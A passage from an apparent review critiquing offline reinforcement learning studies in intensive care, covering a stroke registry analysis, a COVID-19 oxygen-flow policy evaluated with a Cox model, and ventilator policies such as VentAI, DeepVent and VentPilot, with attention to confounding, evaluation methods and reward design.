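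Importance sampling was no use here because the effective sample size was 0.21% of the patients, even with only two decisions. This was partly because clinicians chose some strategies 35 times as often as others. Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation, and then removed from the reward what a separate model could predict from the patient's condition at admission.

| Reward | Estimated gain over physicians | p-value |
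|---|---|---|
| Three-month outcome | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| With a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Three-month outcome minus its prediction at admission | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Outcome and deterioration, each minus its prediction | +0.0025 | 0.291 |

The gain fell from +0.0133 to −0.0004 when the outcome was disability after one year. Rhee attributes this to "reward-embedded confounding", meaning that the reward reflected how ill patients were at admission as well as how well treatment worked.

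A sensitivity analysis for unrecorded confounders had not revealed a problem. The gain of +0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which measures how strong confounding would have to be to explain the gain away. That looks very reassuring, although Rhee had to use an approximate, non-standard conversion to calculate it. But the E-value concerns factors missing from the records, and severity at admission was recorded.

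Rhee's explanation is open to question. The subtracted prediction depends only on the patient's condition at admission. Both policies start with the same patients, so in theory the subtraction shifts both values equally and leaves the gap unchanged. The gap may have shrunk because the fitted Q-functions had not fully separated severity from treatment. Rhee also trained a new policy for each reward and dropped the separate terms for death and good recovery from the adjusted reward, and either change could have affected the gap. The results are strong evidence that the original gain was fragile, but weaker evidence about what caused it to shrink.

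Other analyses also support there being little real benefit. When treatments were compared without reinforcement learning, most of the apparent effect also disappeared after adjustment, and a direct analysis found no significant reduction in repeat strokes. The adjustment could have removed some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate. But even the largest three-month gain, +0.0101, was about 6% of the smallest difference that stroke researchers consider important to patients.

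Rhee turned this experience into a checklist for other studies:

- Confirm the result with fitted Q-evaluation.
- Do not rely on importance sampling if the effective sample size is below 10% of the patients.
- Calculate how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be.
- Repeat the evaluation after removing predictable severity from the reward.
- Compare the result with methods that do not use reinforcement learning.
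- Check whether findings for subgroups are stable.

Rhee checked three well-known studies against the checklist, including the AI Clinician paper, and none reported fitted Q-evaluation. The 10% threshold is a rule of thumb, and nobody has yet validated the checklist outside this one stroke registry.

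## The oxygen-flow study judged by a survival model

Zheng and colleagues used a Cox model, rather than any of the estimators in the previous section, to predict what would happen under their oxygen policy. The study, published in December 2021, is a good worked example because its supplement prints the Cox coefficients, so readers can check whether the claimed reduction in deaths follows from the model.

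### How the policy was trained

The records cover 1,372 patients at four hospitals in New York University's health system. All were at least 50 years old, had tested positive for COVID-19 and received oxygen in hospital between March 2020 and January 2021. Their average age was 69.7, and 35% were women. The paper's title refers to intensive care, but the stated entry criteria require only oxygen treatment in hospital.

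The state contained demographic details, smoking, body mass index, existing illnesses, six vital signs and 36 laboratory tests, each with less than 28% of its values missing. Zheng and colleagues filled the gaps by linear interpolation, which draws a straight line between the measurements on either side. If a patient's potassium was 4.0 at 6 am and 6.0 at 6 pm, the noon value would be filled in as 5.0, using a 6 pm result that did not yet exist at noon. The software therefore learned partly from information that a bedside version would not have.

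The action was a flow between 0 and 60 litres a minute, with no device or oxygen fraction specified. A high-flow nasal cannula at 40 litres a minute can deliver anything from ordinary air to almost pure oxygen. Causal estimates assume that a treatment has the same effect however staff deliver it. Smit, Krijthe and colleagues call this assumption consistency in *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review of 60 studies. They consider it plausible for most intensive-care treatments, but it is doubtful for an action that specifies only a flow rate.

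Zheng and colleagues used the reward from the first section's example, +15 for survival and −15 for death. They trained the policy with DDPG, an algorithm that Fujimoto and colleagues found unreliable on fixed records. The main safeguard was to stop training when the average squared difference between recommended and delivered flows had not improved for 500 iterations. This kept the recommendations closer to physicians' choices on average but did not limit how far any single recommendation could differ from them.

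The researchers trained on data from three hospitals, tested on the fourth, and repeated this until each hospital had been the test site. This is stricter than usual, since 13 of the 16 reinforcement learning studies of real patients that Smit and colleagues reviewed used data from a single intensive-care unit. But the four New York hospitals belong to one health system and may share treatment habits.

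Zheng and colleagues trained the policy on observed survival and used the Cox model only afterwards, to predict seven-day survival where the recommended and delivered flows differed by 10 L/min or more. They counted smaller differences as agreement. Errors in the Cox model therefore could not shape the policy during training, as they could in Peng and colleagues' approach. However, the policy and the Cox model were both fitted to records in which physicians may have given more oxygen to sicker patients. Both could therefore link high flow to deaths that were caused by severe illness, so a good score from the Cox model is not independent evidence that the policy improves survival.

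### The reported benefit

Estimated seven-day mortality was 5.37% under the policy (95% confidence interval 4.94 to 5.80) and 7.94% under physicians' care (7.41 to 8.47). The policy's average flow was 19.24 L/min, 1.28 L/min lower than physicians'. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the policy could save lives and conserve oxygen, which was scarce in many countries at the time.

The recommended flow was within 5 L/min of the delivered flow 29% of the time and within 10 L/min 44% of the time. A margin of 10 L/min is generous because women received 6.41 L/min on average, so a recommendation to stop a typical woman's oxygen would count as agreement. Two flows chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 60 L/min would fall within 10 L/min of each other 31% of the time.

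Mortality was lowest, at 1.7%, where the two flows differed least, and it rose as they diverged in either direction. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that both too little and too much oxygen did harm, but a useless policy can produce the same U-shaped chart. Smit and colleagues, who include Komorowski of the AI Clinician study, advise against using the chart because it does not adjust for confounders. Eight of the 16 studies mentioned above used it, and six of those reported no other evaluation.

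### What the Cox model predicts about oxygen

In the main article, Zheng and colleagues list demographics, vital signs and laboratory tests as the Cox model's predictors, but do not mention oxygen flow. If flow had not been a predictor, changing it could not have changed the model's predictions, and the comparison would have been meaningless.

The supplement shows that the model included oxygen flow, with a coefficient of 0.01 per L/min. Each extra litre a minute therefore raises the predicted hazard of death by about 1%. The published model has no interaction terms, so this effect is the same for every patient, and the model predicts that everyone is safest with no oxygen. Taking a patient from 60 L/min to zero would cut the predicted hazard by 45%, since exp(−0.6) is 0.55.

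This is implausible for a patient with failing lungs. The likely explanation is confounding by indication, as in the earlier example where a helpful high flow appeared to double the death rate. Adjusting for severity could have reduced the problem, but the final model includes little information about breathing. Besides flow, its predictors are age and 14 laboratory measurements. Oxygen saturation was a candidate, but the final model omits it, along with all the existing illnesses. Breathing rate was not one of the two vital signs considered.

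The model includes the pressure of oxygen in the blood, with a coefficient that rounds to zero. That pressure is hard to interpret alone, since the same reading is much more worrying in a patient on 60 L/min of oxygen than in one on 2 L/min. The delivered flow therefore indicates how badly the lungs are working, and its coefficient mixes that information with any effect of the oxygen itself.

### A benefit too large for the change in flow

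Confounding could explain why the model favours lower flow, but not the size of the reported benefit. At 0.01 per L/min, an average cut of 1.28 L/min lowers the hazard by only about 1.3%, whereas the reported mortality fell by a third.

The last column below shows what the published coefficient implies for each group, starting from its mortality under physicians and multiplying the hazard by exp(0.01 × the change in average flow).

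| Patients | Average flow, delivered and recommended (L/min) | Mortality under physicians | Reported mortality under the policy | Mortality implied by the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.52, 19.24 | 7.94% | 5.37% | 7.8% |
| Women | 6.41, 6.33 | 2.99% | 2.18% | 3.0% |
| Aged 80 or over | 18.96, 14.28 | 21.73% | 15.86% | 20.8% |
| With diabetes | 20.31, 25.22 | 8.25% | 7.73% | 8.6% |
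| With stroke | 15.94, 21.78 | 12.95% | 9.15% | 13.7% |

For women, the average flow hardly changed, yet estimated mortality fell by more than a quarter. In patients with stroke, the policy raised the flow by nearly 6 L/min, which should have increased the predicted risk, but estimated mortality fell by 29%. Estimated mortality also fell despite significantly higher average flows in patients with diabetes or dementia, those aged 50 to 65, and those with a body mass index of 30 to 35.

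Zheng and colleagues present the higher flows for patients with stroke or diabetes as agreeing with other research, which found that such patients more often needed oxygen or breathing support. That research shows that these patients were sicker, but not that a higher flow than physicians chose would help them.

The policy could have lowered predicted deaths without changing average flow much, by cutting flow sharply for the patients at highest risk and raising it for those at low risk. But to produce the whole reported benefit this way, it would have had to cut flow by a risk-weighted average of about 40 L/min, twice the average flow delivered. Even if the unrounded coefficient were 0.015, the largest value that might round to 0.01, the cut would still be about 27 L/min. The printed coefficient comes from a model fitted to all four hospitals together, and the models used in each test may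 have differed, though probably not enough to explain the discrepancy.

Another possibility is that the two mortality figures were calculated in different ways. The article does not make clear whether the physicians' figure comes from recorded deaths or from the Cox model. Suppose it comes from recorded deaths, while the policy's figure combines recorded deaths where the flows agreed with predicted deaths where they did not. An invented set of 1,000 cases shows what could happen:

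| Cases | Number | Recorded deaths | Deaths counted for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flows agree | 440 | 12 | 12 (recorded) |
| Flows differ | 560 | 68 | 42 (predicted) |
| All | 1,000 | 80 (8.0%) | 54 (5.4%) |

Even if the Cox model predicts the same 42 deaths whichever flow these patients receive, the apparent benefit is 2.6 percentage points, close to the published 2.57. All of that benefit comes from the model predicting too few deaths among the patients on whom the policy and physicians disagreed. A model with little information about breathing could easily make this error if those patients were sicker than their laboratory results suggested. This is a conjecture about the study, but the researchers could settle it by using the Cox model to predict deaths under the flows physicians actually delivered, then comparing those predictions with the recorded deaths in the cases of disagreement.

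### What the validation statistics can support

Zheng and colleagues offer three results as evidence that the Cox model can estimate unobserved outcomes. One is a C-index of 0.83, which measures only how well the model ranked patients, so it is not evidence that the predicted risks are the right size or that the coefficient for flow is correct.

The study also reports a cosine similarity above 99.9% between predicted and actual survival. Cosine similarity treats two lists of numbers as arrows and measures how closely their directions match, with 1 meaning identical. If survival is recorded as 1 and death as 0, a model that predicts survival for everyone misses every death but still has a similarity equal to the square root of the survival rate. With 7.94% mortality, that is √0.9206, or about 0.96.

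A similarity above 0.999 between individual patients would require almost perfect prediction, which is hard to reconcile with a C-index of 0.83. The calculation may have used survival rates for groups, where high values are easy to reach. Suppose that 96%, 94%, 92% and 86% of patients survive at four hospitals, and a model predicts 92% for each. The similarity is 0.9992, yet the model predicts twice the true mortality at the first hospital and about 57% of it at the last.

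The remaining result is a paired chi-squared test with a p-value below 0.0001, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as showing no significant difference between predicted and actual survival. If the test assumes no difference, a p-value that small is evidence that predicted and actual survival do differ. The usual paired test for yes-or-no outcomes, McNemar's test, compares how often each of the two kinds of mistake occurs. If a model predicted survival for 80 patients who died and death for 30 who lived, the test statistic would be (80 − 30)² / (80 + 30) = 22.7, which gives a p-value of about 0.000002. That model would have predicted 50 too few deaths, and this kind of error could create a false benefit in the calculation above.

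If the study instead used an ordinary test of association, the small p-value shows only that predictions and outcomes were related, which is true of many poor models. A large p-value in McNemar's test would not have proved accuracy either. With 80 false positives and 80 false negatives, the statistic is zero and the p-value is 1, even though 160 predictions are wrong.

The article lists accuracy as a fourth measure but does not report its value. At this death rate, predicting survival for every patient would be 92% accurate. A calibration table would have been more useful, comparing predicted and recorded deaths at each level of risk, both where the policy agreed with physicians and where it did not.

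### An unclear endpoint and narrow intervals

It is unclear which deaths the study counted. The article bases the reward on seven-day survival in one passage and on in-hospital mortality in another, while the supplement lists a reward of +15 for discharge. For the evaluation, the article counts seven days from a treatment, but the supplement measures time from admission.

A patient who dies in hospital on day 9 gets −15 under one of these definitions and counts as a survivor under another. Such cases may be common, since a quarter of the patients stayed more than 12.2 days after diagnosis. Half stayed less than 2.9 days, so the seven-day result for many patients depends on what the researchers knew or assumed about them after discharge.

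The published averages also seem to be taken over measurements rather than patients. Physicians gave men 22.66 L/min on average and women 6.41. The overall average of 20.52 is possible only if women have about 13% of the weight, although they were 35% of the patients. The averages for the recommended flows imply the same 13%. If the mortality estimates use the same weights, patients with many measurements count for more, and 7.94% is not the share of patients who died.

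This would also explain the narrow confidence intervals. The standard error of the average flow is 0.07 L/min. With 1,372 independent patients, the standard deviation of flow would be only 2.6 L/min, which is impossible when men and women differ by 16 L/min. The calculation apparently treated repeated measurements of the same patient as independent. For comparison, if 7.94% of 1,372 patients had died, the 95% confidence interval for that rate alone would run from about 6.5% to 9.4%, nearly three times as wide as the published one.

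Even intervals that correctly accounted for the sampling of patients would omit other sources of error. The Cox coefficients are estimates, and training the network again could produce a different policy. Unmeasured severity could also bias the result, and adding patients from the same hospitals would not remove that bias.

### What would have made a stronger case

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had few patients and many missing values, that they would need more data to cover the range of patient conditions, and that the New York patients may not represent others. They also say that a randomised trial comparing the policy with clinicians would be needed to show whether it works. Yet they conclude that the recommendations "significantly reduce the mortality rate", which is a much stronger claim than the evidence allows.

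Testing the Cox model on an obviously bad policy would have taken little work. For a group with the study's average flow and mortality, the published coefficient implies that turning off everyone's oxygen would reduce deaths from 7.94% to about 6.5%. A model that predicts this should not be used to evaluate oxygen treatment.

A better analysis would begin by describing the trial the researchers would ideally have run, an approach called target trial emulation. They would specify who enters, which treatment rules they are comparing, when follow-up starts and ends, and which outcome they are measuring. For example, they could compare usual care with a rule that lowers the flow whenever oxygen saturation stays above a set level, and count all deaths within 28 days of the first high-flow treatment. They would then have to choose one endpoint and one starting time.

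Smit and colleagues recommend this approach and suggest evaluating learned policies with the methods for sequential treatment described earlier, such as inverse probability weighting. More than a quarter of the studies they reviewed estimated effects both with and without correcting for the way earlier treatment changes later measurements. The correction changed the estimates substantially in most of these studies and reversed the direction of the effect in some.

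Weighting would also have relied on the few patients whose treatment kept matching the policy. If the policy and physicians agreed within 10 L/min at 44% of decisions, and agreement at one decision were unrelated to agreement at the next, only 1.6% of patients, about 23 of the 1,372, would match the policy at five decisions in a row. Agreement probably persists within patients, so the real number would be higher, but the study may still have been too small to evaluate a policy that departs so often from practice.

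Results from other algorithms and rewards would also have helped. Zheng and colleagues report only one of each, so readers can't tell whether the result depends on that choice. In the stroke study, Rhee compared five families of algorithms using the same reward and found no evidence of improvement from any of them. The small gains appeared only in some of the later comparisons among 14 reward designs.

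Researchers can also check covariate balance, meaning whether patients who received different treatments look alike after adjustment for their differences. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied such checks to offline reinforcement learning for treatment recommendations. They concluded that either the existing studies have a high risk of bias or the available balance measures are inadequate for assessing them. In either case, they argue, the studies cannot be considered statistically robust. Even good balance on recorded characteristics would not rule out differences in unrecorded ones.

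No later study appears to have replicated the oxygen result or directly critiqued it. Outside researchers would find either difficult, because the agreement with the university's ethics board does not allow sharing of the patient data. The code is available from the first author on request, so they could test the method on patients from another health system.

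## Ventilator policies trained on past patients

Staff have more to decide with a ventilator than with an oxygen supply, and a setting that improves today's measurements can injure the lungs over the following days. Most ventilator policies choose some or all of three settings, each of which can do harm if it is too high or too low.

| Setting | Harm if too low | Harm if too high |
|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume (the size of each breath) | Carbon dioxide builds up in the blood | Overstretching causes inflammation and fluid in the lungs |
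| PEEP (the pressure left in the lungs between breaths) | Parts of the lung collapse, and blood passes through them without picking up oxygen | Less blood returns to the heart, so the heart pumps less |
| Oxygen fraction (the share of oxygen in the gas) | Organs get too little oxygen | Oxygen damages the lungs and other organs |

The evidence is clearest for tidal volume. Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, cite solid evidence for limiting it to 6 mL per kilogram of ideal body weight, which is calculated from height and sex. Meuwese, Oppersma and colleagues (2026), in *The “respiratory envelope”, an aviation-inspired framework for patient tailored mechanical ventilation*, write that low volumes and pressures have greatly improved outcomes for patients with injured lungs, but that the risk of injury may also depend on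 how stiff a patient's lungs are and how much collapsed lung can reopen. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, report no consensus on the best values for PEEP and oxygen.

These settings are hard to learn from records partly because their benefits can appear before their harms. Large breaths and high oxygen tend to raise blood oxygen at once but can increase the risk of lung injury and death (Lee, Mahendra and Aswani, 2025, *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation*). A reward based on oxygen saturation four hours later would therefore favour them. A reward for survival at 90 days could reflect the later injury, but three days of four-hour steps contain 18 decisions that all share that one result. Confounding by indication adds to the problem, because clinicians give the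 highest PEEP and oxygen mostly to patients whose lungs are failing.

### Weaning and sedation

Weaning means reducing a patient's dependence on the ventilator until staff can remove the breathing tube. Liu and colleagues note that weaning too early and weaning too late are both associated with higher mortality. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017) trained a policy to choose when to wean patients and the accompanying sedation. They used MIMIC-III records of 8,860 admissions by 8,182 adults who had spent more than 24 hours on a ventilator, and represented the patient's state with 32 features, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (2019). Every ten minutes, the policy decided whether the patient should be on or off the ventilator. Prasad and colleagues trained it with fitted Q-iteration,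 using decision trees in one version and a neural network in another.

Prasad and colleagues based the reward on a weaning protocol from the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. The reward increased with stable vital signs and successful removal of the breathing tube, and decreased with each extra hour on the ventilator and with reintubation. They reported that the policies showed promise in reducing reintubation and keeping patients stable.

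*Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) uses a similar reward. Its published formula scores heart rate, breathing rate and blood pH with the same S-shaped curve, regardless of their units. If heart rate rises from 120 to 140, past the protocol's limit of 130, its score drops by about 1. Assuming a normal range of 7.3 to 7.5, a fall in pH from 7.4 to a life-threatening 7.0 lowers the pH score by only 0.002. pH therefore has almost no effect on the reward unless the researchers rescale the measurements first.

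A more serious weakness is that Yu and colleagues excluded patients who died. They cited Prasad and colleagues to support the view that many deaths in intensive care have causes unrelated to ventilation or sedation. But weaning too early does cause some deaths. Suppose staff wean 100 patients early and 100 similar patients late. In the early group, ten patients die and nine of the 90 survivors need reintubation. In the late group, two die and ten of the 98 survivors need reintubation. Among survivors, early weaning has the lower reintubation rate, 10.0% against 10.2%, and fewer hours on the ventilator. Software trained only on survivors would therefore recommend early weaning, although it led to five times as many deaths.

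The evaluation is also uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) cites a later analysis of the same weaning problem, in which Jagannatha and colleagues examined the limitations of standard off-policy evaluation and how to make it more useful in clinical work.

### VentAI

Peine and colleagues developed VentAI, a policy that chooses tidal volume, PEEP and oxygen fraction every four hours for up to 72 hours. Each setting has seven ranges, which makes 343 possible actions. The state has 44 features, and the reward is +100 for survival to 90 days and −100 for death within that time. They trained VentAI with Q-learning on 11,943 periods of ventilation from MIMIC-III. They also tested it on 25,086 periods from the eICU database, which lacked 90-day outcomes, so they used death in hospital instead.

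VentAI recommended tidal volumes of 5 to 7.5 mL/kg about three times as often as clinicians used them, and oxygen fractions above 55% about 60% less often. The smaller breaths are consistent with the trial evidence. However, the average tidal volume was 8.3 mL/kg in the Boston records, from 2001 to 2012, and already down at 7.5 mL/kg in the eICU records, from 2014 and 2015. Peine and colleagues acknowledge that current practice is probably closer to VentAI's recommendations, so even if the benefit in the old records was real, it may be smaller now.

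The VentAI paper estimates a return of 83.3 for VentAI and 51.1 for clinicians. The best version scored 93.6 in validation, which the paper calls an improvement of 42.6%. That figure is the difference in points from the clinicians' return, and the percentage improvement would be 83%.

The clinicians' score of 51.1 looks too low. In the Boston data, 15.8% of patients died within 90 days, so the average recorded return without discounting is 84.2 − 15.8 = 68.4. Peine and colleagues also report a gain of only 22.6 points over "observable clinician behavior", which would put clinicians at about 71. Discounting might explain part of the difference, but it would lower VentAI's score too. In the eICU data, VentAI scored 84.1, which Peine and colleagues compare with the clinicians' 51.1 from Boston. Hospital mortality in the eICU group was 13.2%, which gives an undiscounted return of 73.6. Against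 that return, VentAI's advantage falls from 33 points to about 10.

Two patients, a 46-year-old man with end-stage kidney disease and an 82-year-old man recovering in a cardiac surgery unit, illustrate how optimistic the model is. Both died, so each had a reward of −100. Peine and colleagues report that VentAI's settings "resulted in" rewards of +96 and +98, but neither man received those settings. The figures are the model's own estimates, and they imply a risk of death of at most 2% for two very sick men.

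VentAI also changed the settings more often than clinicians did throughout the 72 hours. For the older man, it made 25 changes, compared with the clinicians' five. Peine and colleagues interpret this as a sign of individualised treatment. The frequent changes may also arise because VentAI groups patients' measurements into clusters, a practice that Lee and colleagues criticise for losing detail. A small change in one measurement can move a patient into a different cluster with a different recommendation, even if the patient's condition is essentially the same.

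### DeepVent

In *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues kept VentAI's database, 72-hour period and 343 actions but replaced its clusters with a neural network that takes 36 variables as input. They trained this policy, DeepVent, with conservative Q-learning to avoid overrating rare actions.

The final reward is +1 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −1 otherwise. At earlier steps, the reward is the change in a modified APACHE II score, divided by the score's range. APACHE II measures how far a patient's vital signs and laboratory results are from normal, and a higher score means a sicker patient. Kondrup and colleagues removed oxygen fraction and breathing rate from the score because including them might have rewarded the policy simply for choosing normal-looking settings.

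They compared policies with fitted Q-evaluation, counting only survival, so DeepVent got no credit in the evaluation for improving the APACHE score.

| Policy | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.502 |
| Imitation of physicians | 0.572 |
| DeepVent trained on survival only | 0.729 |
| DeepVent trained on survival and APACHE II | 0.743 |

The second row is a reason for caution. A policy that imitates physicians should do about as well as they do, but it scores 0.07 higher, almost 30% of DeepVent's advantage. The physicians' value comes from recorded outcomes, while the other three values come from fitted Q-evaluation, so this difference in method may explain part of the gap.

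A larger problem is the discount factor of 0.75, which Kondrup and colleagues chose after a search that included 0.99. In an 18-step episode, the reward for survival is discounted to 0.75¹⁷, or 0.0075, at the first decision, so the difference between living and dying is 0.015. On the standard scales, the nine remaining APACHE variables total 44 points, so a one-point change in the next four hours is worth 0.023. At the start of ventilation, one point on the severity score therefore affects the reward more than whether the patient survives. The discount also rewards temporary improvements. If the score improves by one point and worsens again a day later, 82% of the reward for the improvement remains.

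The published values are hard to reconcile with this discount factor. Physicians could score 0.502 only if patients typically spent about eight hours on the ventilator. The evaluation probably used a factor much closer to 1, in which case it measured performance on a different objective from the one DeepVent was trained to maximize.

The reward as printed also has the wrong sign. It subtracts the old APACHE score from the new one, so the reward is positive when a patient gets sicker. This may be a misprint, since the stated aim is to encourage improvement. Readers can check this in the public code.

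Kondrup and colleagues emphasise safety more than the estimated benefit. DeepVent mostly chose tidal volumes of 5 to 7.5 mL/kg, whereas a policy trained with an ordinary form of deep Q-learning often chose volumes above 15 mL/kg, which clinicians rarely use. The ordinary policy's estimated values also exceeded 1, the highest possible return. These results are good evidence that conservative training prevented some dangerous errors, but weaker evidence that DeepVent has learned what is safe, because conservative Q-learning raises the estimates for actions in the records and so favours clinicians' usual choices.

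DeepVent and VentAI also differ on PEEP. VentAI chose the lowest range, up to 5 cmH₂O, 27% less often than clinicians did, while DeepVent chose it most of the time. Both policies learned from the same hospital's records with a reward for 90-day survival, and both scored well above clinicians. Their high scores therefore give little guidance on which PEEP to use.

Kondrup and colleagues acknowledge that their results are estimates from a single location and recommend testing in simulators or clinical settings. They still expect DeepVent to improve outcomes significantly and eventually to run ventilators automatically.

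### Testing policies under six rewards

Roggeveen and colleagues checked whether policies that score well under one reward also score well under another. They studied 1,118 admissions of COVID-19 patients to Dutch intensive-care units, averaging 12.8 days. They used one-hour steps and 158 features. The policy chose either no ventilation or a range for PEEP and a range for oxygen fraction.

The intermediate reward combined two measures of lung function, the P/F ratio and dead space. The P/F ratio is the pressure of oxygen in the blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled air, and dead space is the share of each breath that does not take part in gas exchange. The final reward combined death, length of stay and where patients went after leaving hospital. Nobody knows how much the intermediate reward should count relative to the final reward, so the researchers trained policies with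 six weights, from 0.25 to 8.

They trained 69,120 deep Q-networks and derived two policies from each. One always took the action with the highest Q-value. The other, which they call "king-knight" after the chess pieces, could move PEEP or oxygen only to a neighbouring range while the patient was on the ventilator. They scored all 138,240 policies with a single off-policy estimator, and 17,182 did well. They then rescored those under the other five weights, and 44% failed.

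The test is useful for exposing policies whose apparent success depends on an arbitrary choice of weight, but passing it is less informative. All six rewards use the same components, and the same estimator scored every policy on the same test patients (about 335 if the stated 30% split applies). Unrecorded confounders could therefore bias all six scores in the same direction, and with so many policies and so few patients, some would pass by luck.

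Roggeveen and colleagues found that one model with good scores had passed both rounds but was biased against combining PEEP of 10 to 14 cmH₂O with 80 to 100% oxygen. They consider this a possible reason to reject the model, although its recommendations otherwise looked clinically reasonable.

The king-knight rule prevents sudden jumps, so the restricted policy cannot recommend the sharp increase in PEEP and oxygen that a rapidly deteriorating patient may need. The rule does not prevent gradual drift, however. If staff followed the policy every hour, it could still move a patient from the lowest range to the highest within several hours.

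The P/F ratio can rise when a patient's blood oxygen falls, a problem Kondrup and colleagues avoided by removing oxygen fraction from their score. A patient with a blood oxygen pressure of 80 mmHg on 50% oxygen has a ratio of 160. If staff reduce the oxygen to 40% and the pressure falls to 70 mmHg, the ratio rises to 175, and the policy is rewarded as if the patient had improved.

Roggeveen and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces the problems of off-policy evaluation but does not solve them. It also takes a lot of expert work. They doubt that adjusting two settings will help much unless clinicians also optimise sedation, circulation and other treatment.

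### VentPilot

VentPilot, which researchers from Seoul National University Hospital, Mayo Clinic, Weill Cornell and New York University published in October 2026, combines offline reinforcement learning from patient records with intensivists' preferences. Azra Bihorac, whose group works on similar methods, reports in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) that the study included 4,296 adults. The researchers used data from 3,002 to develop the system, 283 in Seoul for internal validation and 1,011 at Mayo Clinic for external validation.

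Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo Clinic. The researchers used weighting to make the patients more comparable, but nobody had assigned any patient to treatment guided by VentPilot, so the result is an association between the care patients received and their outcomes.

Bihorac points out that clinicians may agree with an algorithm more often when a patient is easier to manage, which is also how a useless policy can produce a U-shaped mortality chart. Suppose, as an invented example, that patients with an easy course average 22 ventilator-free days and those with a difficult course average 6, whatever their ventilator settings. If 70% of the high-agreement group and 40% of the low-agreement group have an easy course, the groups average 17.2 and 12.4 ventilator-free days, a difference of 4.8 days that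 the algorithm's recommendations did not cause.

Weighting removes this difference only to the extent that researchers can tell from the records which patients were easier to treat. If they measure agreement over a whole stay, recovery can also cause agreement, because a recovering patient needs routine settings that both the clinician and the software would choose.

The Mayo Clinic result makes it less likely that the association is limited to one hospital, but easier patients may receive more predictable care in both places. VentPilot also scored higher than clinicians under fitted Q-evaluation, but that score is in units of the study's reward, so it does not confirm the difference of 5.0 or 3.1 days. VentPilot's developers acknowledge the limits of retrospective data and call for clinical evaluation of the system's safety, usability and impact.

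### How ventilator-free days combine death and duration

Researchers usually count ventilator-free days over 28 days and give zero to anyone who dies in that time. A patient who comes off the ventilator for good after eight days and survives gets 20. A patient who dies on day 25 gets zero, even if they came off the ventilator after eight days, and so does a patient who is still on the ventilator at day 28.

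For a group of patients, the average is the share who survive multiplied by the survivors' average number of ventilator-free days. This allows faster weaning to make up for extra deaths:

| Policy | Survival | Average for survivors | Average for all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20 days | 16.0 days |
| B | 76% | 22 days | 16.7 days |

Policy B scores higher even though four more patients in every 100 die. When survivors average 20 ventilator-free days, preventing one death adds as much to the score as taking 20 survivors off the ventilator a day earlier. Few clinicians or patients would accept that trade-off, but training on this reward favors policies that make it.

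An increase of five ventilator-free days can also mean different things. If 80% of patients survive and survivors average 20 ventilator-free days, the increase could come from survivors leaving the ventilator about six days sooner, with no lives saved. Preventing deaths could not explain the whole increase in such a group, because survival would have to rise to 105%. Researchers who use this measure should therefore also report mortality and time on the ventilator separately.

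A designer using ventilator-free days as a reward might give the learner +1 for every day a patient spends alive and off the ventilator, which provides more frequent feedback than waiting until day 28. But a patient who came off after eight days and died on day 25 would earn about 17 points, instead of the zero given by the usual definition. To match that definition, the designer would have to subtract those points at death. Even then, a discount factor below 1 would leave some of the credit in place, because it would shrink the later deduction more than the earlier rewards.

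### What each reward leaves out

Every reward treats some very different results as equal. For example:

| Reward | Results with the same score |
|---|---|
| Survival at 90 days | Going home after a week; still being on a ventilator on day 90 |
| Oxygen saturation, as in Lee and colleagues' formula | Saturation staying at 96%; saturation falling from 96% to 80% |
| Ventilator-free days | Dying on day 2; leaving the ventilator on day 29 and recovering |
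| Clinicians' preferences | A helpful setting and a harmful one that clinicians like equally |

The oxygen example comes from a policy that Lee and colleagues trained on 10,739 periods of ventilation in MIMIC-III. Their reward is the change in oxygen saturation over four hours, counted only if saturation is below 95% both before and after, minus a penalty for tidal volumes of at least 10 mL/kg or oxygen fractions of at least 60%. The cut-off is meant to avoid encouraging too much oxygen, but as written, the reward gives no penalty for a fall from 96% to 80% and 14 points for a subsequent rise to 94%. A policy could therefore earn more by letting patients deteriorate and recover than by keeping them stable. A rise from 90% to 96% also earns nothing, even though a rise from 90% to 94% earns four points.

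The penalties greatly reduced the use of high oxygen. Lee and colleagues used the records to simulate patients' progress and compared policies trained with and without the penalties. A small decision tree chose at least 60% oxygen in 99% of steps without the penalties and never with them. Among patients who still ended below 95%, saturation fell by an average of 1.9 points after the penalised tree's choices, so the tree may have withheld oxygen from patients who needed it. A more flexible neural network used high oxygen in 38% of steps without the penalties and 12% with them, and saturation rose slightly in both cases among patients who ended below 95%.

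Clinicians' preferences can fill some of these gaps, because clinicians weigh considerations that no single measurement covers. Yu and colleagues tried to infer those preferences from treatment records using inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the reward that best explains the recorded decisions. They concluded that clinicians who were weaning patients paid more attention to stable heart and breathing rates than to oxygen levels and ventilator settings. The method assumes that the recorded decisions were close to optimal, so if clinicians habitually wean too late, the inferred reward will favor late weaning.

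Agreement with clinicians has the same limitation as a measure for evaluating a system. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* is the protocol for a prospective study of another ventilator system. Its primary endpoints measure how much of the time the system's recommendations match the settings staff use, and ventilator-free days are a secondary endpoint. High agreement would suggest that clinicians find the advice acceptable, but not that it improves on their decisions.

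Intensivists' preferences may also differ from their patients'. Roggeveen and colleagues suggest letting patients influence the reward, for example by saying how much they value survival relative to quality of life. Many ventilated patients are sedated and cannot answer, so these weights would often have to come from relatives or from the patients' own earlier statements.

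## Experiments that change the reward and keep the records

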